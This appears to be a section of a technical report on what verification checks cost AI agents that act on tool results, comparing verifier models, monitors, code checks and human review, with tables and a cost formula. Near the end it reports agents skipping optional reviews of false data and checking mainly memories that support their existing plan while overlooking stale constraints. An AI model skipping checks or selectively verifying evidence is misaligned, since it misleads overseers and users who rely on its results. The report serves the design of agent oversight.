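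An operator can also wait before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that responding to every alarm is expensive when intruders are rare, but that ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative.

### What a verifier costs an agent

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of having a model approve each action before an agent takes it. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, handled 165 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, three times each. In one version, the agent worked alone. In two others, the same model also acted as a planner and a verifier, and rejected actions went back to the agent for revision.

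These two versions made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as the plain agent and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that model providers usually charge for. Some of this overhead comes from the planner, so these figures overstate how much verification alone adds.

The paper's subtitle describes a trade-off that depends on the horizon, meaning how many turns of conversation the agent has. The results don't show success falling steadily as conversations get longer. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed by the plain agent, then by the version whose verifier also had the company's rules:

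| Model and domain | Within 5 turns | Within 15 turns | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 16.0 / 9.3 | 22.7 / 22.0 | 22.7 / 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 4.1 / 6.7 | 21.2 / 21.2 | 21.2 / 21.2 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 2.7 / 3.3 | 22.0 / 20.7 | 28.7 / 25.3 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 1.2 / 0.0 | 4.6 / 4.3 | 4.9 / 5.5 |

The clearest loss is in the first five turns of GPT-OSS-20B's airline tasks, and it disappears by the end. The number of turns also measures how much time the agent had, not how long the task was.

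Sah and colleagues stress that agents rarely recovered after the verifier rejected something, but the agents rarely succeeded even without an interruption. They completed 21.3 percent of tasks with no interruption, 18.7 percent of those with a rejection but no tool error, and 7.7 percent of those with both.

Little of this applies directly to data checks. The verifier judged whether actions followed the company's rules, not whether the data were correct, and a digest comparison in code needs no extra model calls. Recovering from a failed check is probably difficult for data too. If the runtime rejects the only source of a revenue figure, the agent can't finish the task unless it has another source or permission to answer without the figure.

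### Comparing the costs

The fastest checks run in ordinary code. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of how agents hand work to one another, reports that its checks of signatures, formats and fixed rules take microseconds. The table compares these checks with other kinds. A dash means the study gives no usable figure.

| Check | Added time | Added calls | Added money or tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
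| Signatures and rules in code (*Signed but Not Safe*) | Microseconds | No model calls | – |
| Signed receipts (Basu) | Under 15 ms per response | No tool calls | – |
| Fetching again or asking another source (Basu) | 200–500 ms | At least one network call | Free for SEC filings |
| A second attempt at the task (Tao and Yin) | 17–23 s | One more full attempt | – |
| A monitor model (Kaynar and colleagues) | – | 6.4 model calls per task | – |
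| A planner and verifier (Sah and colleagues) | – | 60–120% more model calls | 100–180% more tokens |
| Known-answer probes (Chen and colleagues) | – | Up to 512 tool calls per tool | – |
| Review by a person | – | None | $5 in the example |

The figures come from different tasks and machines, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Checks also differ in how often they run. An operator can probe a tool once a day and spread the overhead over thousands of answers, but a verifier model adds overhead to every task.

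When alterations are rare, even a small cost per task can make each one expensive to catch. Suppose each task uses one tool result and normally costs 10 cents in tokens. A planner and verifier would add 10 to 18 cents per task, or $100,000 to $180,000 over a million tasks. If those tasks included 100 altered results and the verifier caught them all, each catch would cost $1,000 to $1,800.

### Saving expensive checks for consequential results

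An operator can run checks that use few resources on every result and keep the more demanding ones for results that could do serious damage. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation with 20 actions per task to compare ways of choosing which actions deserve more scrutiny. Each action could get a quick check, a trial run in a safe copy of the system, or a person's approval. The paper's method, also called CASEL, bases the choice on the probability of failure, the possible harm and the resources each option uses.

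With the same amount of computing, choosing by probability of failure alone left 14.8 percent of tasks with a seriously harmful action. CASEL reduced this to 7.0 percent. Ranking actions by probability times harm did slightly better, at 5.8 percent, but sent 45 percent more actions to a person. Giving every action only the quick check left 15.5 percent and used twice as much computing. Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each option works instead of measuring it, so the simulation supports the ranking of the methods but not the exact percentages.

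A similar calculation shows whether a better check justifies a higher price. According to *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), it does when:

```
extra cost <= loss × (1 - g) × μ × extra share of errors caught
```

Here *μ* is the probability that the input is already wrong, and *g* is the probability that the agent makes its own error, which this check wouldn't prevent. Suppose a false result costs $10,000, one in 10,000 results is wrong, and the agent makes no errors. Raising detection from 95 to 99 percent is then worth at most 4 cents per result. If the agent makes its own error half the time, the improvement is worth only 2 cents.

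The timing of checks also matters. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) studied agents that write software. Checking only in the closing phase of a task covered 4 percent of steps and cost 1.29 times as much as no checking. The agents solved 76.6 percent of tasks this way, compared with 75.0 percent when a check ran every five steps and covered 21 percent of steps. The difference is small, and these checks compared possible actions, not data. For a financial agent, the equivalent would be to check the revenue figure just before it enters a report or triggers a trade.

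### Why ordinary code should make the comparison

A few lines of code can check whether 450 and 540 differ by more than the permitted rounding, quickly and with the same result every time. A language model is still useful for matching a user's question to the right company and period, or for judging whether a passage supports a claim. The runtime should compare the figures and decide whether to release the result, so that the model can't skip the check after accepting the false figure.

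Models often skip checks when they have the choice. In Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi's experiment, agents that could ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result did so in 7 of 54 attempts with false data. All seven attempts ended in the right answer, though agents may ask for a review mainly when an error is easy to spot. When the software required a second look, accuracy rose from 72 to 100 percent for one model and from 82 to 100 percent for the other. Some of the gain came from repeating the call and getting clean data, and the problems were easy enough to solve without tools.

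Models can also check the wrong things. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) reports that agents that could check only a few of their stored memories mostly checked those that supported the plan they already had. They were much less likely to check a memory when it stated a constraint relevant to the decision than when the experimenters had removed that constraint. An agent that has already decided to buy a company's shares might check the figures behind its decision and overlook an outdated trading restriction.

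Code can fail as well, so the operator has to decide in advance what happens when a check produces no verdict. *Signed but Not Safe* counts an unreadable verdict from a model checker as no alarm, which is the same result a broken monitor would give. Treating a missing verdict this way may be acceptable for an internal summary, but for a share purchase the runtime should treat it as a failed check and hold the order.
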